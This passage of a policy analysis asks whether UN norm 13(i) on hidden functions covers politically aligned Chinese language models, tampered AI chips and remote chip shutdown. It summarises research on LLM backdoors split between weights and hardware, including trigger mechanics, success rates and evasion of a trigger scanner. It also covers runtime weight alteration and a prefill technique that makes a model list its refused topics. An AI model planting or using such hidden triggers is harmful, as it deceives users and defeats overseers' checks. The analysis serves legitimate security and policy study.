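Hirundo, the company that found weaker code for some customers, has published one of the highest figures. Luria reports that 89.8% of answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were "censored or CCP-aligned" on CCPC-500, the company's own test of 500 questions on politically sensitive topics. The figure combines censorship, bias and propaganda, and it does not describe ordinary use, in which most people ask about other things. Qwen3-Coder scored 46.6% on the same test, so the higher figure does not apply to the whole Qwen family.

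Interpretic AI, which also publishes altered models, asked Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. It used another language model to classify the answers, and 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7%) were classified as censored. Interpretic did not report which model it used for this or whether a person checked the classifications.

Results were more mixed in the broadest recent comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), which put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. One would expect this if developers were trying to satisfy both of the standard's refusal limits, although Ozerov did not test this explanation.

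Some Chinese models openly criticised China. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the UN and others. Ozerov also ranked models by how far their answers favour Beijing, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro came just below Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Most of the models, including American ones, answered more favourably to China in simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger in Chinese models. American developers do not train their models to meet Chinese standards, so part of the effect probably comes from the Chinese text that every developer collects. Ozerov also found that forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, which is a reason not to compare percentages from different tests too closely.

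### Hosted services and downloaded weights

A chatbot on a Chinese company's website can censor an answer that the underlying model is able to give. The Censored Planet Lab, a research group at the University of Michigan, studied the network traffic of hosted Chinese services, using five models and 80 queries in three languages. In one example, Qwen had begun an answer about surveillance in China, with links to Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, when a "data_inspection_failed" error appeared. The name suggests that a separate check on the server stopped the answer.

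ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared models' answers on Hugging Face and on platforms for Chinese users in 2024. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baichuan answered differently on the two. DeepSeek's answers favoured the Chinese Communist Party on both, which suggests that the bias came from training and not just a filter.

Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids the server's filter but still gets whatever the developer trained into them. The case under norm 13(i) is stronger for the weights, because foreign companies build them into their own products. A filter on a server in China is easier to defend as part of running a local service, though foreign users may get the filtered answers too.

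### Retraining the models

Several companies sell or give away versions of Qwen without the political alignment. Interpretic's altered model gave censored answers to 4 of the 113 sensitive questions, down from 98. Hirundo reported a fall from 89.8% to 2.8% on its own test. These results suggest that much of the suppressed information was still in the weights, although Interpretic warns that substantive answers may be incorrect.

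Nous Research and Hirundo both altered model weights to remove censorship. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company trained to "reinforce Western values" and tested with 803 prompts in seven categories. Hirundo calls its process "Westernization". Both descriptions are candid, because a developer who removes one political outlook usually leaves or adds another. Nous Research published its training data and test questions, so outsiders can check what it changed.

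A model's original alignment can survive later changes to it. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen favoured China less but that the original lean could still appear. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some models Japanese companies had built from Chinese ones kept Chinese political correctness. A Japanese company's product could therefore give customers answers influenced by Chinese rules.

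### Political rules in the United States and elsewhere

The US government, like China's, wants to influence what models say. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or the judgments are "readily accessible to the end user".

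The American order is much narrower because it sets conditions for government contracts, and a company that rejects them can still sell the same model to everyone else. A Chinese provider that ignores the Interim Measures can lose the right to offer its service to the public. The difference is smaller for users abroad. Neither government wrote its rules for them, but a developer may comply by changing the one model it supplies to all its customers.

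Both governments published their rules. The American order does more to make the model itself transparent, since vendors can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. But the order's idea of neutrality is political, because the only ideology it names is one that the president's opponents tend to support.

Other governments have acted in response to particular AI answers. In March 2024 India told platforms that their AI models must not threaten the integrity of elections and that they needed permission before offering unreliable models. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked posts by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, that insulted President Erdoğan. That November, French prosecutors began investigating Grok posts that denied facts about the Holocaust. France's law against Holocaust denial is public, and courts can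 review how prosecutors use it, but it still limits what a model may legally say about history.

### The case for calling it a hidden function

No government appears to have argued at the UN that political alignment in an AI model breaches norm 13(i), but parts of that argument are persuasive.

Much of the behaviour is plainly deliberate, and foreign users often do not know about it. The Chinese rules are public, but the lists that providers use to apply them generally are not. Each provider compiles its own questions and at least 10,000 keywords, and updates the keywords every week. A company in Brazil that downloads Qwen gets performance figures and a licence, but usually no list of the subjects on which Alibaba trained the model to be careful.

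The distortion also affects answers on subjects where a user would not expect it. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, tested models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. Some often stopped discussing the country in question and recited China's official positions instead.

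Ozerov found that some models, even while doing routine tasks, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Someone who asked only for a summary or a picture may pass on this political claim without noticing it. OpenAI's latest image model also did this, so the problem can arise without a Chinese developer or a Chinese law.

China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) disputes the view that manipulation mainly affects answers in Chinese and so spares foreigners, noting that China's leaders have paid more attention to international public opinion since the late 2000s. That gives them a motive to influence foreigners, but the evidence of a campaign to do so is weak. The Interim Measures cover only services for the mainland public. Ozerov also found that telling a model it was working for an American company generally reduced its pro-China lean, which is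 the opposite of what a campaign aimed at foreigners would need.

### The case against

Censorship in a model is harder to call a hidden function when anyone can test for it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen avoids subjects such as Tiananmen Square. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) reports that Can Rager and David Bau wrote the start of DeepSeek-R1-0528's answer themselves, which got the model to list topics it would refuse to discuss. The same technique gave a completely different list in Chinese. Rager and Bau released their code, so any ministry can repeat the test before it buys a model. Even Luria, who argues that political alignment is dangerous in coding models, writes that "censorship in a chatbot is visible".

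This argument is good for refusals but weaker for omissions and slanted wording, which a tester finds only by knowing what to look for. But a model backdoor with a secret trigger is much better hidden than either.

The harm test in the 2021 United Nations guidance is a bigger obstacle. A one-sided answer about Tibet does not meet the test because, like the Pravda network's propaganda, it misleads people without compromising a system. If political training also weakens a model's code, that weakness could meet the test regardless of the opinions the model expresses.

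Chinese regulators also treat backdoors and political content separately. Their standard directs providers to inspect models regularly for backdoors and remove them, and it covers political content in an appendix on risks in training data and answers.

A definition of "harmful hidden function" that included undisclosed political training would also be too broad. It would cover nearly every commercial chatbot, and governments would decide which ones to complain about. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and to handle disputed subjects in particular ways, and few publish everything they did. Nous Research argues that the leading laboratories all share a remarkably similar worldview and have all shown political bias.

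These objections are stronger than the opposing arguments. Political alignment is deliberate and sometimes hidden, but it does not by itself cause the kind of harm the guidance describes. The practical harm is also uncertain. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, notes that researchers have only just begun to study how chatbots influence people's views and decisions.

### States that treat content as a security threat

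Governments disagree about whether the UN's cyber talks should deal with content. Russia and China prefer the term "information security", which covers content as well as computer systems. In a 2009 agreement, members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation listed threats that included information harmful to other countries' political systems and "spiritual, moral and cultural" life. The United States and European governments generally speak of cybersecurity and want the norms to protect networks, devices and data. They fear that a UN rule on harmful content would make censorship look legitimate.

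In 2015 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct that connects this disagreement to supply chains. States would try to secure the supply chain for ICT goods and services so that others could not exploit a dominant position to threaten their "political, economic and social security". That wording could cover a foreign AI model that changes what citizens think. It would also cover Chinese models used in other countries, and Beijing might object to that application. The United Nations experts only "noted" the proposal in 2021 and did not include its wording in their guidance on norm 13(i).

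The same experts, including those from the United States, Russia and China, did agree that states' covert information campaigns were a worrying threat. UNIDIR reported that disinformation was again among the main concerns at the Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026. But states can consider disinformation a threat without agreeing that a norm on product security covers it.

States can also raise the subject at the UN Human Rights Council. Смородська (2026), in *В ООН оновили резолюцію про дезінформацію*, reports that the Council backed a resolution from Ukraine and several other states on countering disinformation's effects on human rights. The Council approaches the subject through people's rights, whereas norm 13(i) approaches it through the security of products.

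### How a broad reading could restrict speech

If states accepted that a politically harmful answer is a harmful hidden function, an authoritarian government could complain that a foreign model described a jailed opposition leader as a political prisoner. It could ask the developer's home state to "prevent" such answers, or ask Hugging Face to remove Arete-27B because, in its view, Nous Research had secretly planted Western propaganda in a Chinese product. Article 20 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures already provides for technical action against foreign AI services that break the rules. A broad norm would let a state present such action as part of an international commitment.

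Norm 13(e) asks states to respect human rights, including freedom of expression, while they secure ICTs. In its guidance on the norm, the United Nations describes this as the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information regardless of frontiers". A model that answers a question about Tiananmen Square helps its user exercise that freedom. Using norm 13(i), the supply chain integrity norm, to suppress the answer would conflict with 13(e).

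Norm 13(e) is also a better basis than 13(i) for criticising state-required censorship, because critics do not have to treat a political answer as malware. But 13(e) is voluntary, and China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant also lets states restrict speech for reasons such as national security if the restriction is lawful and necessary. A government relying on that exception would still have to explain why a chatbot must not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

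Western politicians who call political alignment in Qwen a security threat are treating content as a security matter, a view their own diplomats have resisted for years. APC, an international civil society network, warns in *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights* that the Global Mechanism could harm human rights if its recommendations put state control first.

### Disclosure

Governments could ask developers to disclose how they trained a model to handle political topics, without deciding which opinions are acceptable. A developer that publishes a model's weights would state which countries' content rules it applied, which broad subjects it trained the model to refuse or treat cautiously, and how the model scored on a public set of questions in several languages. The developer would report refusals separately from inaccurate answers.

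Disclosure fits the purpose of norm 13(i) reasonably well. One aim of the 2021 guidance is to "promote choice", and buyers cannot choose sensibly if they don't know how a developer trained a model. The idea should be at least partly familiar to both the United States and China. Disclosure is already one way to comply with the American procurement order. The Standardization Administration of China asks providers to tell users about a service's limitations and to give summary information on the models it uses, although it does not specifically require a list of political restrictions.

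Disclosure has weaknesses. A Chinese company might get into trouble for publishing a list of forbidden subjects, since the list would reveal what the censors want to keep quiet. Developers also cannot disclose a bias that their models absorbed from training data if nobody noticed it. And a person using a translation app will probably never read a statement that came with the model's weights three companies earlier in the supply chain.

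Disclosure can make some of these problems manageable. Outside testers can publish results when a developer will not, as Ozerov did, and a company that builds an app on Qwen can say so in the app. A newspaper editor who knew that a translation tool used official Chinese terms for Taiwan could check for them before publication, although disclosure would not make the model's answers more accurate.

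## Tampered AI chips

A buyer who distrusts a model can copy its weights to another computer and test them there, but the test is reliable only if nobody has altered that computer. Someone who tampers with the chip or server can change what a model does without changing its files.

The wording of norm 13(i) fits hardware better than anything else in the AI supply chain. Accelerators are plainly ICT products, and a secretly added circuit is a hidden function. Researchers have demonstrated such tampering, and leaked documents describe American spies altering network equipment on its way to customers. But nobody appears to have publicly proved a case of tampering with an AI accelerator.

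### Who could alter a chip

Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. The US Department of Defense first discussed the danger publicly in 2005, according to Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Many companies handle an accelerator before it reaches a data centre:

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | The designer's staff and the makers of its design software | The circuit itself |
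| Licensed circuit blocks | Firms that sell ready-made parts of a design, such as memory controllers | The part they supply |
| Fabrication | Foundry staff, and anyone who can reach the files sent to them | The layout or the manufacturing process |
| Packaging and assembly | Firms that join the chip to its memory and build the server | Extra or substituted components |
| Firmware | The vendor, and anyone who exploits a flaw or steals its signing keys | The firmware itself, even after delivery |
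| Shipping | Carriers, distributors, customs officers and spies | The board or the firmware |

A change to the design files affects every chip made from them, not just one customer's chips, as a change in transit would. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single foundry employee with access to the files could swap a few parts of a circuit, and normal production would carry the change into the chips.

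Altering a finished chip is much harder. AI accelerators have features too small for most common chip-editing tools, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). A spy who intercepts a server would therefore probably add a component to its circuit board or replace the firmware.

Tampering could leak a model's weights, corrupt its results or stop the machine. A thief has to get the weights out of the building, so a component near the server's network connection would be more useful than a circuit deep inside the accelerator. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how someone with physical access can extract a whole model from unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

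An attacker can stop a machine or corrupt its results without a way to send data out. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks could make a chip's arithmetic circuits wear out early. The chip would pass its factory tests and start making errors later, which the owner would probably blame on poor manufacturing.

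### A backdoor split between model and chip

The work most relevant to AI splits a model backdoor between the weights and the hardware. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) extended it to language models. They assume a customer gives a model to a supplier, who adapts it to a specialised chip and can alter both.

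The supplier edits the weights so that a trigger produces a recognisable pattern in the model's internal values. A small circuit on the chip checks for the pattern by comparing up to eight pairs of values. When it finds the pattern, it overwrites a few other values, and a further edit to the weights turns that change into the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary chips lack this circuit, so the model answers normally on them even when the trigger is present.

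| Model and attacker's goal | Trigger, ordinary chip | Trigger, altered chip | No trigger, altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B refuses harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| Llama-2-7B refuses harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B obeys harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama-2-7B obeys harmful requests | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.8% |

The percentages are the share of answers that did what the attacker wanted. Microsoft's trigger scanner did not recover the trigger in any test, because the files contain only part of the backdoor. In another version, the trigger was a word the model itself wrote while answering, so screening users' prompts would not have helped. That version made the two models refuse in 99.7% and 99.9% of cases.

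This result is serious for anyone who lets one supplier prepare both the model and the chip, but it applies much less to GPUs in large data centres. The researchers designed their circuit for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and the earlier *HAMLOCK* paper explicitly excluded GPUs. A foundry that makes general-purpose GPUs also doesn't know which models its customers will run, so it would struggle to match a circuit to those models' weights.

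*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a Trojan that needs no change to a model's weights. The attacker tampers with the software that converts the model into a circuit design, making it add a circuit that reduces accuracy after a set count or at regular intervals. The Trojan worked on a real FPGA board, which kept running at nearly its normal speed.

### Attacks on GPU memory

Recent work on GPUs mostly involves existing weaknesses or changes to memory. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in a GPU's memory. Nobody planted that weakness, so it is a vulnerability under norm 13(j) until someone exploits it.

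In October 2026 Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware security checks, published research on changing a model's weights while it runs. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese report). Eclypsium said such an attack could take less than a minute. Nvidia, whose hardware Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. The demonstrations show what an intruder with enough access could do, but they did not involve chips altered in the factory.

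### Looking for altered circuits

The most direct check is to photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with the design. Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips with features of 28, 40, 65 and 90 nanometres. They could not alter finished chips, so one researcher made 40 small changes to the design files. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

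Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers found 37 of 40 manipulations. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of the more than 1.5 million cells (small blocks of logic) they examined, or roughly one in 3,000. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one.

All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers hoped that better images would solve the problem, but Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the pictures and found that the cells themselves caused part of it. In five pairs of 28-nanometre cells, the two cells did different jobs but looked identical. Several pairs were a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

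Dorschel and colleagues then designed a processor in which swapping just two cells gave every program full control of the machine. They did not manufacture it. They also looked at only one kind of image, so a more expensive technique might reveal the swap. Designers can also avoid look-alike cells at little cost. But 28-nanometre technology is old, and leading AI accelerators have much finer features.

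### Why inspection is expensive

Preparing a chip for these images usually destroys it, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. The size of the sample depends on how many chips someone has altered. If a foundry altered every chip, one might be enough. If 1% of a large order is bad, the buyer must destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one bad chip:

1 − (0.99)^299 ≈ 0.95

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 accelerator. At that price, the sample would cost about $9 million, excluding laboratory costs. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip. If spies altered only ten servers bound for one ministry, the manufacturer's own samples would probably miss them all.

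Photographs of the silicon do not show firmware, which vendors update for years. Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. According to Eclypsium, an attacker could have used a flaw in Nvidia's DGX servers to put a lasting backdoor in this controller and then control all the software on the server. Eclypsium also describes firmware implants that remain after the operating system is reinstalled and even after the server is transferred to another cloud customer.

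In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in another maker's controller firmware to its list of vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks, according to Cyber Security News (2026). A server that had no hidden function on delivery can therefore contain one a year later.

### The Supermicro story

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server motherboards from the American company Supermicro. The story named Apple and Amazon among almost 30 affected companies, and Tech Monitor (2018) noted that Bloomberg claimed 17 sources. If the story were true, the tampering would have been a very clear case under the norm, which was then three years old.

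The companies denied it in detail. Supermicro (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip and no customer had told it of one. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, as CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported. An outside audit found no malicious hardware, and by December no other news outlet or researcher had independently confirmed the claims, according to Fortune (2018).

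In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) considered the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that if spies had planted the chips in large numbers, someone would have published a photograph of one by then, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Bloomberg stood by the story and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also denied.

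The denials are not conclusive, since the companies had their reputations to protect and having "no reason to doubt" a company is different from having checked its servers. But no one has publicly produced one of the alleged chips in eight years, so a government should not treat the story as an established breach of the norm. Unproven claims can still do great damage, and Supermicro's shares fell by more than 40% after the report.

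### Interception in transit

The evidence for interception is much better because it comes from the agency that did it. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets*, a leaked internal NSA document, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets. Employees took the shipments to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on. The document describes these as among the "most productive operations" of the unit responsible.

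The text dates from June 2010 and became public in 2014 with a photograph of staff opening a Cisco router's packaging (Engadget, *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers*, 2014). One implant contacted the NSA after several months, and operators then used it to explore the network. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the document identified no particular product or technique, so the company had little to fix. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to decoy addresses (Schneier, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, 2015).

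These were routers and ordinary servers, and the document is older than the norm. But AI servers travel through similar warehouses and airports, so the same method could work on them. As with SolarWinds, the government responsible could defend the operation as espionage. The operation might also fit the Global Commission's exception for targeted operations.

### Attestation

Attestation is a cheaper way to check a chip. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies it. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs a statement containing it. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, presents this as continuous proof that a remote machine is genuine and behaving correctly.

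Attestation addresses the main weaknesses of inspection because it doesn't destroy the chip, works on every chip and can be repeated after each update. It should detect counterfeits that lack a valid key and firmware that an intruder replaced in a warehouse.

The signature covers only what the chip measured, so it doesn't prove that the chip is behaving correctly. An attacker with enough access can change the weights in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed", according to an Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). A designer or foundry that altered the silicon could also leave the signing circuit intact, and the chip would keep producing valid statements.

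According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leading AI chips such as Nvidia's lack a dedicated hardware security module, and tightening security on the chip that does the computing can delay or disrupt its production. Egan explains in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that it is also still difficult to extend attestation from single processors to whole clusters of accelerators.

A further problem for rival states is that a buyer in Beijing who relies on Nvidia's signature has to trust an American company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that mutually distrustful governments could both use, and finds it unclear what would make them trust its chips. Open-source processors are easier to examine but far slower than the best AI hardware. Attestation is therefore worth requiring as protection against theft and interception,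 but it cannot settle a dispute over whether the manufacturer can be trusted.

### The five questions

If a chip contains an extra circuit, someone must have put it there, whereas odd behaviour can appear in a trained model by accident. Intent is less obvious when the change is a swapped cell or early wear. Amgain and colleagues warn that a Trojan's effects could look like a random hardware fault. Even a real access route may have an innocent origin. In 2012 two researchers reported a backdoor in a chip sold for military use, and its manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any such feature.

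A tampered chip contains a function that is hidden from the buyer and, if a foundry or a supplier of design blocks added it, from the chip's designer too. A tracking feature that a government proposes openly is different because it is not hidden.

The harm test in the UN's 2021 guidance applies to tampered AI chips as written, whereas applying it to censorship or to the exploding pagers in Lebanon required a broader reading. Stolen weights are a loss of confidentiality, corrupted results are a loss of integrity, and a stopped machine is a loss of availability.

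Several states could act, including those of the designer, the foundry and the buyer. The foundry is an awkward case because TSMC makes most Nvidia accelerators in Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN and which China claims to represent there. Taiwan's government has the most direct control over those factories but took no part in writing or adopting the norm.

Evidence of chip tampering is hard to verify independently because it is physical. Any laboratory can download a suspect model, but an altered chip may be the only one of its kind, and inspection may destroy it. A foreign laboratory also needs the original design for comparison, and designers guard those files closely. An accused state can claim that the accuser altered the chip. Finding the same change in chips from several customers suggests tampering in the design or at the foundry, while a change in only one shipment suggests interception,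 but neither pattern identifies a government.

Buyers can reduce the danger without knowing who is responsible, for example by blocking unexpected traffic from their servers and comparing important results on hardware from different suppliers. These precautions also work against accidental flaws. Demidov and Persi Paoli criticise norms that deal only with backdoors because such norms separate hidden functions from the other supply chain risks a company has to manage.

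## The Nvidia H20 dispute over tracking and remote shutdown

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company made for Chinese customers. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for a law that would require exporters to make advanced chips traceable, but it published no evidence that anyone had tampered with the H20.

Norm 13(i) clearly applies to a secretly altered chip, but a function that a published law requires is much harder to call hidden. The norm's second sentence probably doesn't cover a location check that buyers know about, though a tracker concealed in a box of servers comes closer to being covered. Remote shutdown could do far more damage than either, even if a published law required it.

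### The Chip Security Act and the summons

American rules restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by buying through companies in other countries. In May 2025 US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to make this harder. The first version gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" in covered chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank analysis, lists export certificates, software checks and regular contact with a server among the possible chip security mechanisms.

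The bill did not require remote shutdown, but Senator Tom Cotton's office said in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* that the bill would direct the Commerce and Defense departments to study other promising mechanisms. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* concluded that this left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

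Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful version of its best chips, to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, PC Gamer reported. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. That claim, if true, would not show that the H20 contained such a function.

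Nvidia replied on 5 August, denying China's accusation and urging policymakers to reject kill switches (Brodkin, 2025, *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch*). A week later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers install themselves. Wccftech reported that it could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia said the software could read data from its chips but not change how they worked, and that it would publish the code for the part customers install. It repeated that the chips themselves had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

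The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this claim. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

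Legislators also softened the bill. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 redraft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" security mechanisms to "secured by" them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits at the customer's site instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit they expected. Under the norm, however, audits have an advantage over electronic checks because counting chips adds no function to them.

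On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but gave no starting date. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the change as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

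Three days later, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that no company could stop smuggling on its own (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

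The Chip Security Act was still not law that day. Lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass.

The trade in H20s had faded much earlier. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to late October 2025. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By November 2026 the Commerce Department was also trying to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. Its new rules require exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia,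 Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

### How a response time limits a chip's location

Software can roughly locate a chip by measuring how quickly it responds to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signature identifies the chip. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

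In optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The message has to go out and come back, so the one-way distance is at most:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the answer after 10 milliseconds, the limit is:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Even at the speed of light in empty space, about 300,000 km per second, the limit would be 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

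A slow answer proves much less than a quick one. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the limit in fibre is 3,000 km, which is far enough to include Shenzhen, but a busy network or an indirect cable could delay an answer from a chip in Singapore by just as much. Each millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 km to the limit. Investigators can therefore use a quick answer to rule out a violation, but they can't treat a slow one as proof that the chip was moved. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the limit from each of them.

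A smuggler could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond to location checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the chip's key, the computer would have to forward each check to Shenzhen, adding a detectable delay. With a copy of the key, it could respond directly from Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

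The same article cites an estimate from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. In fibre, that distance corresponds to a timing error of a third of a millisecond. The method can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighbouring data centres. It also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia and the chip would still pass the check.

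Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool checks GPU integrity cryptographically, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool also uses communication delays. According to Voltgrid News, the tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H20 is from an older generation.

### Remote disabling

A location check alone leaves a chip running wherever it is, while remote disabling stops the chip or limits what it can do. The controller could send a command to switch the chip off, or could require the chip to renew a licence to keep running. Refusing to renew the licence would disable the chip without a command.

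A legislator could combine the two by making a successful location check a condition of the licence. Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review he planned a stricter bill under which a chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. That would give whoever controls the licences power over working data centres. An error or a stolen key could then stop a hospital's computers, just as a hostile order could.

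### Whether a published function can be hidden

Legislators order a legally required location check and the chip's manufacturer builds it, so there is no doubt about who put it there. The check is also not hidden in the ordinary sense if the law is public and the seller tells customers about it. China's regulator complained about the American proposals because it knew about them.

However, disclosure covers only what the law or the manufacturer describes. A law might require location checks without stating who can request one, who holds the keys or what else the firmware can do. If a chip that is supposed to report only its location can also be shut down remotely, the shutdown function is still hidden. China's published rules on AI content leave a similar gap, because each provider keeps its list of forbidden keywords private.

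A company further down the supply chain may also not know what the original buyer agreed to. For example, someone who rents GPUs from a neocloud in Malaysia probably hasn't read the relevant American law. The seller can fix this by disclosing the location check in the rental contract. A buyer of smuggled chips has a weaker complaint, since they bought the chips that way to hide their location.

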